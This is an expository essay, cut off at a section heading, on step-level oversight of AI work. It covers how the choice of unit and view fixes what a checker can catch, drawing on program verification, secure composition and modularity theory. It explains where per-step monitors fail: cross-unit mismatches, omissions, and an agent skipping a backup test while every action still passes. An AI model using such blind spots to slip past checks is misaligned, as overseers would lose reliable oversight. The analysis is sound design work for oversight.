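# How the Choice of Unit Determines What Step-Level Oversight of AI Can Check

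## What step-level oversight is and what a unit is

Step-level oversight means judging an AI system's work piece by piece rather than only by its final result. The pieces may be lines of a mathematical solution, functions in a program, claims in an article or actions of a software agent. The checker may be a person, another AI model or an ordinary program. During training, developers use the checker's verdicts to teach a model which steps to produce. Once the model is in use, a failed check can halt the work or send it back.

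Process supervision trains a model on verdicts on individual steps, while outcome supervision uses only a verdict on the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared them on harder mathematics.

A problem that Lightman and colleagues showed their human labellers illustrates both outcome and process verdicts. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator? The solution calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, rewrites this as 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands it to 5x = 6x − 14, and gets x = 14. The outcome verdict is a single "correct", because 14 matches the reference answer. For process verdicts, the labellers marked every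 line positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a line that is valid but misleading. If the expansion had been 5x = 6x − 7, the outcome verdict would be "incorrect" without showing where the error was, while the first negative process verdict would be on that line.

A process reward model is trained to score each step of another model's work. Depending on its training, a high score can mean that the step is correct or that the final answer will probably be correct. These differ when a later mistake cancels an earlier one. Uesato and colleagues trained both kinds of model. Each gave a prediction after every step, but one learned from labels on the steps and the other from whether the final answer was right. Some researchers also call the second kind a process reward model, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out.

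*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision so that the learner sees every intermediate state and lacks only the labels that mark each one right or wrong. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a process reward model as a function that splits a text into consecutive pieces and assigns a number to each. Under this definition, an outcome reward model is the trivial case with one piece, so choosing between outcome and process supervision already means choosing the size of the pieces.

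The choice matters because the two kinds of verdict often disagree. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students examined solutions by two open-source models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, to 146 competition problems with a definite answer. The answer was right in 80.1% of cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of 31 answers right, none of them by sound reasoning. Those rates are for 2025 models, but later work on other tasks found the same pattern. *PRO-Step* (2026) studied systems that answer questions by retrieving documents. When training examples were chosen by final answers alone, 40.3% of the correct answers had a flawed intermediate step, compared with 26.8% when step scores guided the choice.

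### Boundary, unit and view

"Step size" covers three choices: where to divide the work, which piece receives the verdict, and what the checker sees while judging. The unit is the piece that receives one verdict, and the view is everything the checker sees.

Step boundaries are often chosen for convenience. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start each step on a new line, and Guo and colleagues merged any step shorter than 12 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) into the next one. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the definition of a step an overlooked tension. They argue that, in code, judging every line breaks up the syntax, while judging only whole functions gives too few verdicts. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave up on process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1, partly because fine-grained steps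 are hard to define in general reasoning, according to its report as described in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

Two methods can divide a solution into the same steps and still judge different units. In the faulty solution above, 5x = 6x − 7 leads to the next line, x = 7. That line follows from the one before it, so a verdict on the inference alone is "correct". The labels of Uesato and colleagues instead record whether "the steps so far are correct", so their unit is the solution up to that point, and x = 7 is incorrect along with everything after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that later steps inherit an error, which leaves their individual correctness ill-defined. A prompt reproduced in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) similarly instructs the checker to count a step as incorrect if it is based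 on an earlier error. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by supervising only up to the first incorrect step.

Views range from the bare unit to the whole work and beyond.

- A process reward model typically scores a step from the problem and the steps so far, with no access to later ones. That suits it to judging a solution that is still being written, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains.
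- In *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, separate models check the steps that the main solver considers pivotal. Each sees only the material handed to it and can re-derive quantities with its own tools. Another check then covers the full solution, working back from the answer.
- The annotators employed by Uesato and colleagues had the model's entire solution in front of them and a reference solution as well.

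Guo and colleagues give their checker the later steps as context for where the solution is heading, but require it to judge each step strictly by whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps.

A local check judges one unit using only part of the work, so it can raise false alarms and miss real errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, warn that pieces judged in isolation may fail only because their context is missing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, show how errors can be missed. They distinguish whether a step follows from what came before from whether it properly supports the next step. They prove that two solutions can give identical results on every test of the first kind and still differ in where the reasoning breaks, so no rule built on those tests alone can always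 find the break. The proof depends on treating support for the next step as separate from the next step's own verdict, because a step may, for instance, follow from the problem statement but not from the step before it.

Unit and view can vary independently. Nie and colleagues built a checker of mathematical solutions that changes the unit while keeping the view fixed. It splits a solution in two, splits the parts again, and asks a model to look for errors in each part, always showing it the problem and the complete solution. The model then judges each proposed error in a separate pass. With a fixed limit on how many valid solutions the system could wrongly reject, deeper splitting let it reject more of the invalid ones, though most of the gain had come by the second round of splitting. Each extra round also adds calls to the model, so the smaller units may not explain all of the gain.

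### Three kinds of fault

A within-unit fault is an error that a checker can recognise from one unit alone, such as a line that reads 2 × 7 = 15. A cross-unit fault is an error in how units fit together, even though each unit is acceptable alone. An omission is an error in which a unit or some content is missing.

Researchers have made similar distinctions in particular fields. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates flaws within a step of a reasoning chain from flaws in the chain's organisation, such as a missing necessary step or too many redundant ones, which can occur even when every step looks valid. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes errors in plans that call software tools, including wrong tools, missing tools and steps whose outputs do not fit the next step's inputs. It also has a category for connections that are formally compatible but wrong for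 the request, which are harder to catch because they pass a mechanical compatibility test.

Omissions are hard for step-level oversight to catch because there is no piece to give the checker. To find an omission, someone has to compare the existing pieces with a statement of what should exist, such as the original request.

Three terms from software design describe how pieces relate. Coupling is how much one unit depends on the content of others. Cohesion is how closely the contents of one unit belong together. An interface is what a unit exposes for others to rely on.

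### Two functions and an impulse

The following program computes how much a short engine burn changes a spacecraft's speed. Impulse is force multiplied by time, and dividing it by mass gives the change in velocity.

```python
def burn_impulse():
    """Impulse of the burn, in pound-force seconds."""
    return 100

def velocity_change():
    """Change in velocity, in metres per second."""
    impulse = burn_impulse()
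    mass = 500  # kilograms
    return impulse / mass
```

The program returns 0.2 metres per second. But dividing the impulse by a mass in kilograms gives metres per second only if the impulse is in newton-seconds. Here it is in pound-force seconds, and one pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the true impulse is about 445 newton-seconds and the true change in velocity is about 0.89 metres per second.

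| Unit | What the checker sees in the unit alone | What the view must add to show the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A division sign, a plausible operator | The surrounding formula and both functions' descriptions |
| Line | `return impulse / mass`, the correct formula | The units of measurement of the impulse and of the result |
| Function | `burn_impulse` matches its description; `velocity_change` is right if the impulse arrives in newton-seconds | The other function's description |
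| Plan | "Get the impulse, then divide by the mass": sound physics | The units of measurement in which each step passes on its result |

Checking smaller pieces does not help here, because no token or line is wrong by itself and the program lacks a multiplication by 4.45. Larger pieces help only if they include both functions. A checker that judges the whole program as a single unit has everything it needs. The kind of fault depends on the choice of unit as well as on the error. The mismatch is a within-unit fault for a checker of whole programs and a cross-unit fault for a checker of functions. For a checker of plans, it may count as an omission, since the plan has no conversion step.

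If the checker can see only earlier text, the order of the functions matters too. In the printed order, the checker has already seen the description of `burn_impulse` when it reaches the division, so the division looks wrong. If the order were reversed, the checker would pass the division, and the first sign of trouble would be the words "pound-force seconds" in a function that is correct by its own description. The code also doesn't show which function should change. A conversion in either would fix the program, and only an agreement about the interface, such as a written contract, could determine which function is at fault.

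A check of the outcome depends on what the checker can compare it with. A checker who has a measured value of 0.89 can see that 0.2 is wrong, but not what caused the error. Without a measurement, 0.2 would look unremarkable. *VReAct* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents, adds a separate check between the single step and the final answer. It tests whether the intermediate results fit together, for example whether their types match. This check would catch the mismatch if the types recorded units of measurement, but not if both values were typed only as numbers.

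A mismatch of this kind contributed to the loss of a spacecraft in September 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), ground software supplied impulse data in pound-force seconds instead of the newton-seconds its interface specification required, so the navigation software underestimated the thrusters' effect by a factor of 4.45. The board named this the root cause and listed eight contributing causes, including a verification process in which end-to-end testing of the ground software did not appear to have taken place.

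A more capable checker would not necessarily have done better with the same pieces. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, divide missed errors into exposure failures, where the form in which the checker receives the work never shows the error, and judge failures, where the error is there to see and the checker overlooks it:

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(overlooked | exposed)

Their own system rewrites a solution as a series of states and requires a justification for every change from one state to the next. They tested it on 95 proofs with planted errors, against AI judges that assessed each proof as a whole. It caught 90.6% of hidden premises, compared with 62.5% for the other judges. On arithmetic errors, which are visible in either format, the two did equally well. Each type of error accounts for only part of the 95 proofs, so the percentages are rough, but the advantage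 appeared where they had predicted. The unspoken assumption that 100 means newton-seconds is also a hidden premise. A better checker is less likely to overlook an exposed error, but the unit and the view help determine which errors are exposed. The question for anyone designing step-level oversight is therefore which faults a change of unit or view would reveal and which it would hide.

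## When correct parts guarantee a correct whole

Simple logic can identify the faults that local checks miss however good the checker is. Suppose a piece of work consists of units u1 to un, and the checker passes or fails each unit ui based on its view vi. The work is good if it has some global property, such as "the program returns the true change in velocity". Local checking guarantees that property if every work that passes all n checks is good. A checker that failed everything would satisfy this condition, so to be useful the checks must also pass the good works.

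### Two bits that must agree

Suppose two units are each a single bit and must be equal. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) are good, while (0,1) and (1,0) are bad. Each check covers only one bit. The check on the first bit has to pass a 0 because (0,0) is good, and the check on the second bit has to pass a 1 because (1,1) is good. The bad pair (0,1) therefore passes both checks.

The proof makes no assumption about the checker's ability. Whoever judges the first bit sees the same thing in (0,0) and (0,1), so they have no basis for different verdicts. Randomized checks hardly help, because if they reject each good pair at most 1% of the time, each bit of (0,1) also fails at most 1% of the time, so they reject the bad pair at most 2% of the time.

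The same argument works for any units and views. If every view of a bad work also occurs in the same position in some good work, no set of local checks can reject the bad work without rejecting a good one. But if any view of the bad work occurs in no good work, a check that fails only that view will catch the bad work without rejecting any good work. This assumes that a work passes whenever all its local checks pass. Comparing the checkers' reports of which bits they saw would be another check, with a view of both units.

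There are two ways to repair the example. One is to fix the value in advance, say at 0. Each check then tests for 0, so (0,1) fails at its second bit, but (1,1) also fails, although nothing is wrong with it. The other is to show the checker both bits, so that it can compare them and pass both good pairs.

How much a checker has to see at once depends on the property. To check that all n bits in a string are equal, it only needs to compare each bit with its neighbour. To check that the string contains an even number of 1s, it must see all n bits at once, because flipping a single unseen bit would turn any bad string into a good one. Small views are enough again if the author has to write down, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The checker can then confirm each entry from the previous entry and the current bit, without having to reject any good strings.

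*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents. Suppose a forbidden capability requires combining two others, *a* and *b*. An agent with only *a* and an agent with only *b* are each harmless alone, but together they can reach the forbidden capability. The paper concludes that better component design cannot remove the problem. This is true for checks that cover only what each agent can reach alone. Banning *a* would prevent the problem and could be checked one agent at a time, but like fixing the bit at 0, it would also exclude harmless agents.

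### Hoare triples and contracts

The running count of odd and even is a simple case of a method that computer scientists developed for programs in the 1960s. Building on work by Floyd, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced what is now called a Hoare triple, usually written {P} A {Q}. It means that if condition P holds before program A runs, and A finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Hoare's rule of composition joins two triples:

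from {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, infer {P} A; B {R}

Checking A requires only A, P and Q, and checking B requires only B, Q and R. The shared condition Q serves the same purpose as the bit value fixed in advance.

In the impulse example, let J be the true impulse of the burn in newton-seconds. The program's two main lines then satisfy these triples:

```
{true}         impulse = burn_impulse()   {impulse = J / 4.45}
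{impulse = J}  velocity = impulse / 500   {velocity = J / 500}
```

Both triples are true, but the rule of composition does not apply because the two middle conditions differ. They need not be identical. Under Hoare's rules of consequence, it is enough for the first line's postcondition to imply the second line's precondition. Here it doesn't, unless the impulse is zero. Another line can bridge the gap:

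```
{impulse = J / 4.45}  impulse = 4.45 * impulse  {impulse = J}
```

With this line in the middle, 100 becomes 445 and the program returns 0.89. A chain of n units therefore needs n unit checks and n − 1 checks of the joins between them. Checking a join means comparing two conditions, which doesn't require reading any code.

The guarantee is only as strong as the conditions. If both middle conditions were "impulse is a number", the original two lines would compose, but the proof would show only that the program returns a number. Someone also has to confirm that the first precondition holds and that the last postcondition expresses what the user wanted.

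One check can cover any number of repetitions. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The condition x = r + y × q holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q. The condition therefore holds after any number of passes. For example, dividing 17 by 5 takes (r, q) from (17, 0) through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3), and every pair satisfies the condition.

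Hoare called the property proved this way necessary but not sufficient for correctness. If y is 0, the loop never ends, but the triple is still true because it covers only runs that finish. The rules also assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects. A function that changed a variable used elsewhere would affect other units in a way its own triple did not describe.

A precondition and a postcondition form a contract, a written statement of what a unit requires from its callers and what it guarantees them. Hoare pointed out that once a subroutine is proved to meet its contract, the proof of any program that calls the subroutine can rely on that contract. Programmers can also replace the subroutine with any other that meets the same contract.

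In *POLYVER*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied this to systems written in several programming languages. A verifier for each language checks the procedures in that language against their contracts, and a separate tool checks the whole system using the contracts in place of the code. They prove that any property established from valid contracts also holds for the real system, because a valid contract allows everything the procedure can do. But a property can hold for the real system without following from the contracts, because a contract may also allow things the procedure never does. Suppose a function always returns 100, but its contract promises only a number that is zero or more. A caller that divides by the result will then look unsafe, although the real program never divides by zero. A more precise contract fixes this. In POLYVER, a language model can draft the contracts, which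 the verifiers then check.

### Units that depend on each other

A written derivation has a similar guarantee. If the premises are true, and every step follows from the premises and earlier steps, then every step is true. The proof of this guarantee goes step by step from the beginning, so it requires every inference to be strictly valid. Some arguments made of tiny steps reach a false conclusion although nobody can say which step is wrong. The proof also requires the steps to rely only on what came before. For example, "n is even, because n + 1 is odd" and "n + 1 is odd, because n is even" are both valid inferences, but both conclusions are false when n = 3. A checker that accepts whatever premises a step cites will pass them both.

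Programs that run at the same time often have circular dependencies, because each responds to what the other does. Assume-guarantee reasoning extends preconditions and postconditions to this case. Each component guarantees some behaviour as long as its environment, which includes the other components, behaves as assumed. The reasoning becomes circular when each component's guarantee is the other's assumption.

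*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show that the circle is only sometimes harmless. Two variables, c and d, start at 0. One process repeatedly sets c to the value of d, and another repeatedly sets d to the value of c.

- Suppose the first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Both guarantees hold when the processes run together.
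- Suppose instead that the first guarantees that c will eventually be 1, assuming that d eventually will, and the second again guarantees the reverse. Each process meets its contract, but together they leave both variables at 0 forever.

In the "always 0" case, one process would have to break its guarantee first. Its assumption about the other process would still hold at that moment, so it would be violating its own specification. No such moment exists in the "eventually 1" case, because the variable might always become 1 later. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission". A safety property is one that can fail only by being violated at some particular instant, and circular reasoning is easiest to justify when the assumptions are safety properties.

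Even for safety properties, the contracts have to concern separate components. Abadi and Plotkin note in *A Logical View of Composition* that the rule is unsound if the two guarantees are the same statement. "M holds if M holds" is true for any M, so two copies of it prove nothing about M. The rule is sound in their example of two processes, each with a variable that only it can write to. If each process guarantees never to decrease its variable as long as the other never decreases its own, then neither variable ever decreases. The proof is by induction on the length of the run.

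Abadi and Lamport require a component's guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than its assumption about the environment. If the contract said only "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", a component could break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract, provided the environment broke the assumption later.

A sound rule may still fail to prove some true statements. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several sound circular rules have this weakness and presents one that does not. It also shows how to convert proofs that use its circular rules into non-circular proofs and back. So a proof can be circular without being defective, provided the circular rule it uses is sound.

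### Adequate tests of parts and wholes

Programmers rarely prove their programs correct, and most rely on tests. In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) proposed eight axioms that any reasonable rule for deciding when to stop testing should satisfy. Such a rule measures how thoroughly someone has tested a program and does not certify that the program is correct. Two of the axioms concern parts and wholes.

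The antidecomposition axiom holds that adequate tests of a whole program may be inadequate for one of its parts. Weyuker's example is a program whose sorting routine only ever receives data already in order, so testing the program can never test the routine on unsorted data. A routine that returned its input unchanged would pass every test of the whole program but fail when reused on unsorted data. A correct outcome therefore doesn't show that each unit is fit for other uses.

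According to the anticomposition axiom, adequate tests of the parts may be inadequate for the whole. Weyuker illustrates it with path coverage, a rule that requires tests to follow every route through a program. The following program, a variation on that example, has a fault on one of the untested routes:

```python
def part_one(x):
    if x < 0:
        return 0
    else:
        return 1

def part_two(scale, y):
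    if y > 0:
        return y / scale
    else:
        return 0
```

Suppose a program passes the result of `part_one` to `part_two` as `scale`, and a tester runs it twice, with x = −1, y = −1 and with x = 1, y = 1. Together, the two runs take both routes through each part, so path coverage of each part is complete. But the whole program has four routes, and the tests follow only two. One of the untested routes, taken when x = −1 and y = 1, divides by zero. A program with ten such parts in a row would have 1,024 routes, but two well-chosen tests could still cover both routes through every part.

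Branch coverage is a weaker rule that requires tests to take each branch at least once, in any combination. It does compose, since tests that take every branch of each part also take every branch of the whole. Weyuker considers this a flaw, because a tester could stop after testing the parts and never test how they work together. In the example, the two tests take every branch of the whole program but miss the division by zero, so a rule can compose and still leave faults between the parts undetected.

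### Secure parts in an insecure system

Security is a sharper case, because each part can be proved secure and the whole can still be insecure. Daryl McCullough studied this problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (McCullough, Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives an example with two systems that handle both secret and public messages. In that report, a system is secure if someone who sees only its public messages can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

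System A receives and sends any number of secret messages. It then publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" depending on the total number of secret messages it has received and sent. Because A can send secret messages of its own at any time, an observer who sees "odd" cannot tell how many of the messages were inputs. Every sequence of secret inputs remains possible, so A is secure on its own. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of outputting it, and it is also secure on its own.

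When the two systems are connected, A's secret outputs and its "stop" go to B, and B's secret outputs go to A. Every secret message between them adds one to both counts. If no secret message comes from outside, the counts are equal and both systems announce the same word. But if they exchange three secret messages and A also receives one from outside, A announces "even" and B announces "odd". The difference tells the observer that at least one secret message has come in. Before the systems were connected, A's secret outputs hid its secret inputs, but the observer can now use B's announcement to cancel out those outputs.

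Brackin and colleagues remedy this with a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, it requires that a secret input change nothing that affects the system's later public behaviour. B fails because a secret message arriving just before "stop" changes the effect of "stop". They prove that connecting two restrictive systems always gives a restrictive system. As with the bits, demanding more of each unit makes a local guarantee possible, but the stricter requirement also rejects some units that are secure alone.

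Such failures are often caused by feedback, where a system's output returns to its input. The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes a device with two secret inputs, H1 and H2. It publishes H1 ⊕ H2 ⊕ R, where R is a random bit and ⊕ means adding bits and dropping any carry. It also outputs R on a secret channel. Since R is random, the published bit reveals nothing about the secret inputs. But if someone connects the secret output to H2, the two copies of R cancel and the device publishes H1.

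Noninterference is a property that bars secret inputs from affecting public behaviour. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that a system composed without feedback has this property if all its parts do. They also gave a way to preserve it when composing systems with feedback.

Assume-guarantee rules do not cover these properties directly. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean explains that whether a system leaks depends on the whole set of runs it could produce, so no single run can settle it. Suppose one system can produce every combination of secret input and public output, while another always copies the secret input to the public output. The first reveals nothing about the secret and the second reveals all of it, yet every run of the second is also a possible run of the first. This is the same argument as the one about the two bits, with runs in place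 of bits. A checker that sees only one run of an agent therefore cannot check this kind of property, even if the run is complete.

### Why omissions pass

Under local checking, a work passes if every unit in it is acceptable. If each check depends only on its own unit, removing one unit cannot make another fail. A work that passes will therefore still pass after someone deletes units from it, even if they delete all of them. So local checks cannot guarantee any property that deleting units could destroy.

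Suppose a user asks an AI agent to back up a database, test the backup and then delete the original. The agent makes the backup and deletes the original without testing the backup. A checker that judges each action alone may still pass both actions, because the user asked for both.

Checking how units fit together catches some omissions. If the contract for deletion requires a tested backup, the missing test appears as an unmet precondition. In the impulse example, the missing conversion appears as a mismatch between two conditions. The check catches an omission only when a later unit depends on the missing one and the later unit's contract records that dependence. If the user had also asked the agent to email a colleague when it finished, the check would not catch a missing email, because no other step would need it.

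An omission of that kind can be detected only by comparing the steps with the request. In a chain of Hoare triples, the final postcondition can express the request. If it includes "the colleague has received an email", any valid chain that reaches it must contain a step that sends one. A valid chain can still miss a requirement that nobody wrote down.

The same problem arises in formal theories. Weyuker needed a separate axiom to establish that an empty set of tests is never adequate. The coverage rules Weyuker examined depend mainly on the program's code, so tests can cover every line of a program that lacks a feature its users asked for. Abadi and Plotkin define a safety property so that cutting a run short can never violate it. An agent that stops before doing anything useful therefore breaks no rule of the form "never do this".

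A deadline can turn an omission into a violation at a definite step. "The variable will eventually be 1" never fails at any particular step, but "the variable will be 1 by step 10" fails at step 10 if the variable is still 0. A deadline also exposes the problem with the two copying processes. Suppose the first must make c equal to 1 by step 10, assuming that d is 1 by step 10. If d becomes 1 only at step 10, the first process cannot copy it until step 11, so it fails its own contract, and a local check can detect this.

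## Where modularity theory says to cut

If two units have to agree on something, a check on either one alone can miss a disagreement. So the best places to divide work are where the pieces need to agree on little. Programmers began to study how to find such places around 1970, when they had to divide large programs among several people.

### An index divided in two ways

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a program that produces an index. The program reads a set of lines and makes every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then lists all the shifts in alphabetical order. From the single line "parts make wholes", it would produce:

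```
make wholes parts
parts make wholes
wholes parts make
```

A good programmer could write this program in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as a large project for several people. For Parnas, a module is a piece of work that someone is responsible for.

The first decomposition has five modules:

1. Input reads the lines and stores them in memory, with four characters packed into each machine word.
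2. Circular Shift makes a table of where each shift begins.
3. Alphabetizing puts the table in alphabetical order.
4. Output prints the shifts, using the sorted table and the stored lines.
5. Master Control runs the other four in sequence.

The second decomposition adds a module called Line Storage, which holds the lines. Other modules can reach them only through its functions, such as `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character c of word w in line r. Input now passes each line to Line Storage. The Circular Shifter offers similar functions, as if it held a second set of lines containing all the shifts. The Alphabetizer offers a function that returns the shift at a given position in alphabetical order. Output and Master Control do much the same work as before.

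Both designs work, and Parnas points out that the finished programs could even be identical. The designs differ in how far a change spreads. Suppose the programmers decide to stop packing four characters into a word. In the first decomposition, Input has to write the characters differently, and the modules after it have to read them differently. In the second, only Line Storage changes, because no other module depends on how it stores the characters. Parnas traced five such changes:

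| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the first decomposition | Modules affected in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line Storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | All | Line Storage |
| Making a table of the shifts instead of storing them in full | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Sorting everything once, in advance | Alphabetizing, Output | Alphabetizer |

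The first design is also harder to understand. A reader of Output has to know something about the three modules before it, because some features of the tables make sense only if you know how those modules work. Parnas concluded that the first system "will only be comprehensible as a whole" and that the second does not have this problem, but called this a subjective judgement.

The same difference affects what a checker has to see. Suppose the program marks the end of each word with one special character but looks for a different one when reading the words back. In the first decomposition, Input writes the mark and Alphabetizing looks for it, so this is a cross-unit fault. In the second, Line Storage does both, so a checker can find the fault by reading that module alone.

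The first decomposition turns each major step of the processing into a module, as a flowchart would. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings. Parnas argued that starting from a flowchart is almost always a mistake, and that designers should start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change. Such decisions usually matter at several points in the processing, so the modules will not correspond to steps.

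In an earlier version of the paper, Parnas (1971) also wrote that choosing the number and size of modules does not determine the decomposition. Likewise, in step-level oversight, two checkers can use units of the same size and still miss different faults.

### Reasoning traces are cut by time

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Dividing it into successive steps cuts it by time, the criterion Parnas rejected. Parnas was writing about programs, so applying his criticism to reasoning traces is an inference. If it holds, a decision made early in a trace will affect many later steps, and a checker will need to see that decision to judge those steps.

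A step in a written solution can state its result explicitly, whereas the flowchart modules pass on tables that make sense only to someone who knows how the other modules work. In the fraction problem from Lightman and colleagues, a checker can confirm that x = 14 follows from 5x = 6x − 14 without knowing where that equation came from. The equation plays the same role as the middle condition in Hoare's rule of composition.

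But a trace can state every intermediate result and still leave out a decision behind one of them. Suppose a model estimates when a support team will clear its backlog:

1. The team closes 30 tickets a week.
2. That is 6 tickets a day.
3. There are 90 tickets left, so the work will take 15 days.
4. If the team starts on Monday 1 June, it will finish on 15 June.

Step 2 divides by five, so a "day" is a working day, but step 4 counts calendar days. Fifteen working days would end on Friday 19 June. A checker that sees only steps 3 and 4 has no reason to object, because step 2 set the meaning of "day". If step 3 had said "15 working days", the checker could have found the error from those two steps.

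Cutting by time therefore does less harm when steps state the decisions they rely on as well as their results. A developer can also keep successive steps as the units but show the checker the earlier steps that involve the same decision. When judging step 4, for example, the checker would see every earlier step that affects what "day" means.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a way to measure how well a division separates the parts, which Parnas's later criterion does not do. The method is to compare the interactions between parts with those inside them. In a nearly decomposable system, the interactions between parts are comparatively weak but not negligible.

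Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and each room contains cubicles separated by thin partitions that insulate poorly. The following table shows part of Simon's matrix for the building. Cubicles A1 to A3 are in one room, and B1 and B2 are in another. Each number is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference.

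| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **A3** | 0 | 100 | – | 0 | 2 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | – |

If we count each pair once, the links between the two rooms total 6 and those within the rooms total 300. Grouping A3 with the B cubicles would still give one group of three and one of two, but the links between the groups would total 104.

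After a few hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room, although the rooms may still differ. After several days, it is nearly even throughout the building. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperatures. One thermometer per room is then enough to describe the whole system.

The result of a subtask can serve the same purpose as the thermometer. If later work uses only that result, a checker of the later work can ignore how the model obtained it. But unlike with heat flow, the links between pieces of AI work can be few and still matter a great deal. A weak link carries little heat, whereas a single number passed between two functions can spoil the final answer, as in the impulse program.

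Simon also observed that an outline shows relations among the main parts and relations inside each part. It leaves out details that connect subparts of different parts, so these are likely to be lost. A checker that sees only an outline of a plan may miss faults that depend on those details.

Local checks can save a great deal of work when the parts are independent. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Finding the combination by trial and error would take 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Each click is a local check on one dial, and it works because that dial's correct setting does not depend on the others. If the safe instead opened whenever all ten dials showed the same number, no dial would have a correct setting of its own for a click to signal.

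### Grades of coupling and cohesion

Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, turned similar ideas into practical advice for programmers. They judged the coupling between two modules by three factors:

- how complicated or obscure the connection is
- whether it refers to a module as a whole or to something inside it
- whether one module passes the other data, passes it instructions about what to do, or modifies its code

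Coupling between modules is weakest when they only pass data and strongest when one modifies another's code. In AI work, the weakest coupling might occur when one agent asks another for the exchange rate on a given date and receives one clearly labelled number. The strongest might occur when one agent rewrites another's instructions while the other is working. Nobody could then judge the second agent's work without knowing what the first had changed and when.

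Shared memory creates many connections. If M modules share N variables, Stevens and colleagues count N × M × (M − 1) paths along which errors and changes can spread, so three modules that share 25 variables have 150 paths. By the same formula, five AI agents that share a file with 20 notes would have 400. Most of these paths may never cause trouble, but a checker cannot rule them out by looking at one agent. Giving each agent access only to the notes it needs would reduce the number of paths.

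A module can also cause failures without containing an error. Stevens and colleagues describe one that returns 0 and 1 alternately. If several programs use it, each must call it an even number of times before another program uses it. A program that stops after an odd number of calls will make the others fail, even though the module is working as designed.

To grade cohesion, which they called binding, they defined six levels, listed here from weakest to strongest:

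| Grade | What connects the contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidental | Nothing meaningful | Four unrelated instructions that happened to occur together in several places |
| Logical | They are the same kind of task | "Edit all data" |
| Temporal | They also happen at the same time | Everything a program does when it starts |
| Communicational | They use the same data | "Print and punch the output file" |
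| Sequential | The output of one is the input of the next | "Read next transaction and update master file" |
| Functional | They all serve a single function | "Compute square root" |

The first two levels are much weaker than the rest, and functional cohesion is much stronger than all the others.

A checker that receives a reasoning trace in 200-token blocks could easily get a unit with coincidental cohesion, such as the end of one calculation, a remark about formatting and the start of another. A unit with functional cohesion would be a complete subtask, such as computing the total price of an order from its quantities and prices. The checker could then judge the whole unit against a single purpose.

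Stevens and colleagues note that turning the blocks of a flowchart into modules can produce sequential cohesion. They rate it second best, which is less harsh than Parnas's verdict, but far below functional cohesion, because a stage of processing may contain several functions or only part of one. A step in a reasoning trace can have the same problem.

They also suggest describing each module in one sentence. If the sentence needs a comma or more than one verb, the module probably does more than one thing. If it includes words such as "first" or "then", the module's parts are probably grouped by when they happen. "Find the monthly payment" would pass this test, but "convert the interest rate, then start the payment formula" would not.

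They treat module size only as a warning sign. They advise a closer look at modules with fewer than five or more than 100 executable statements, because a very small module may not perform a whole function and a large one may perform several.

### Counting dependencies

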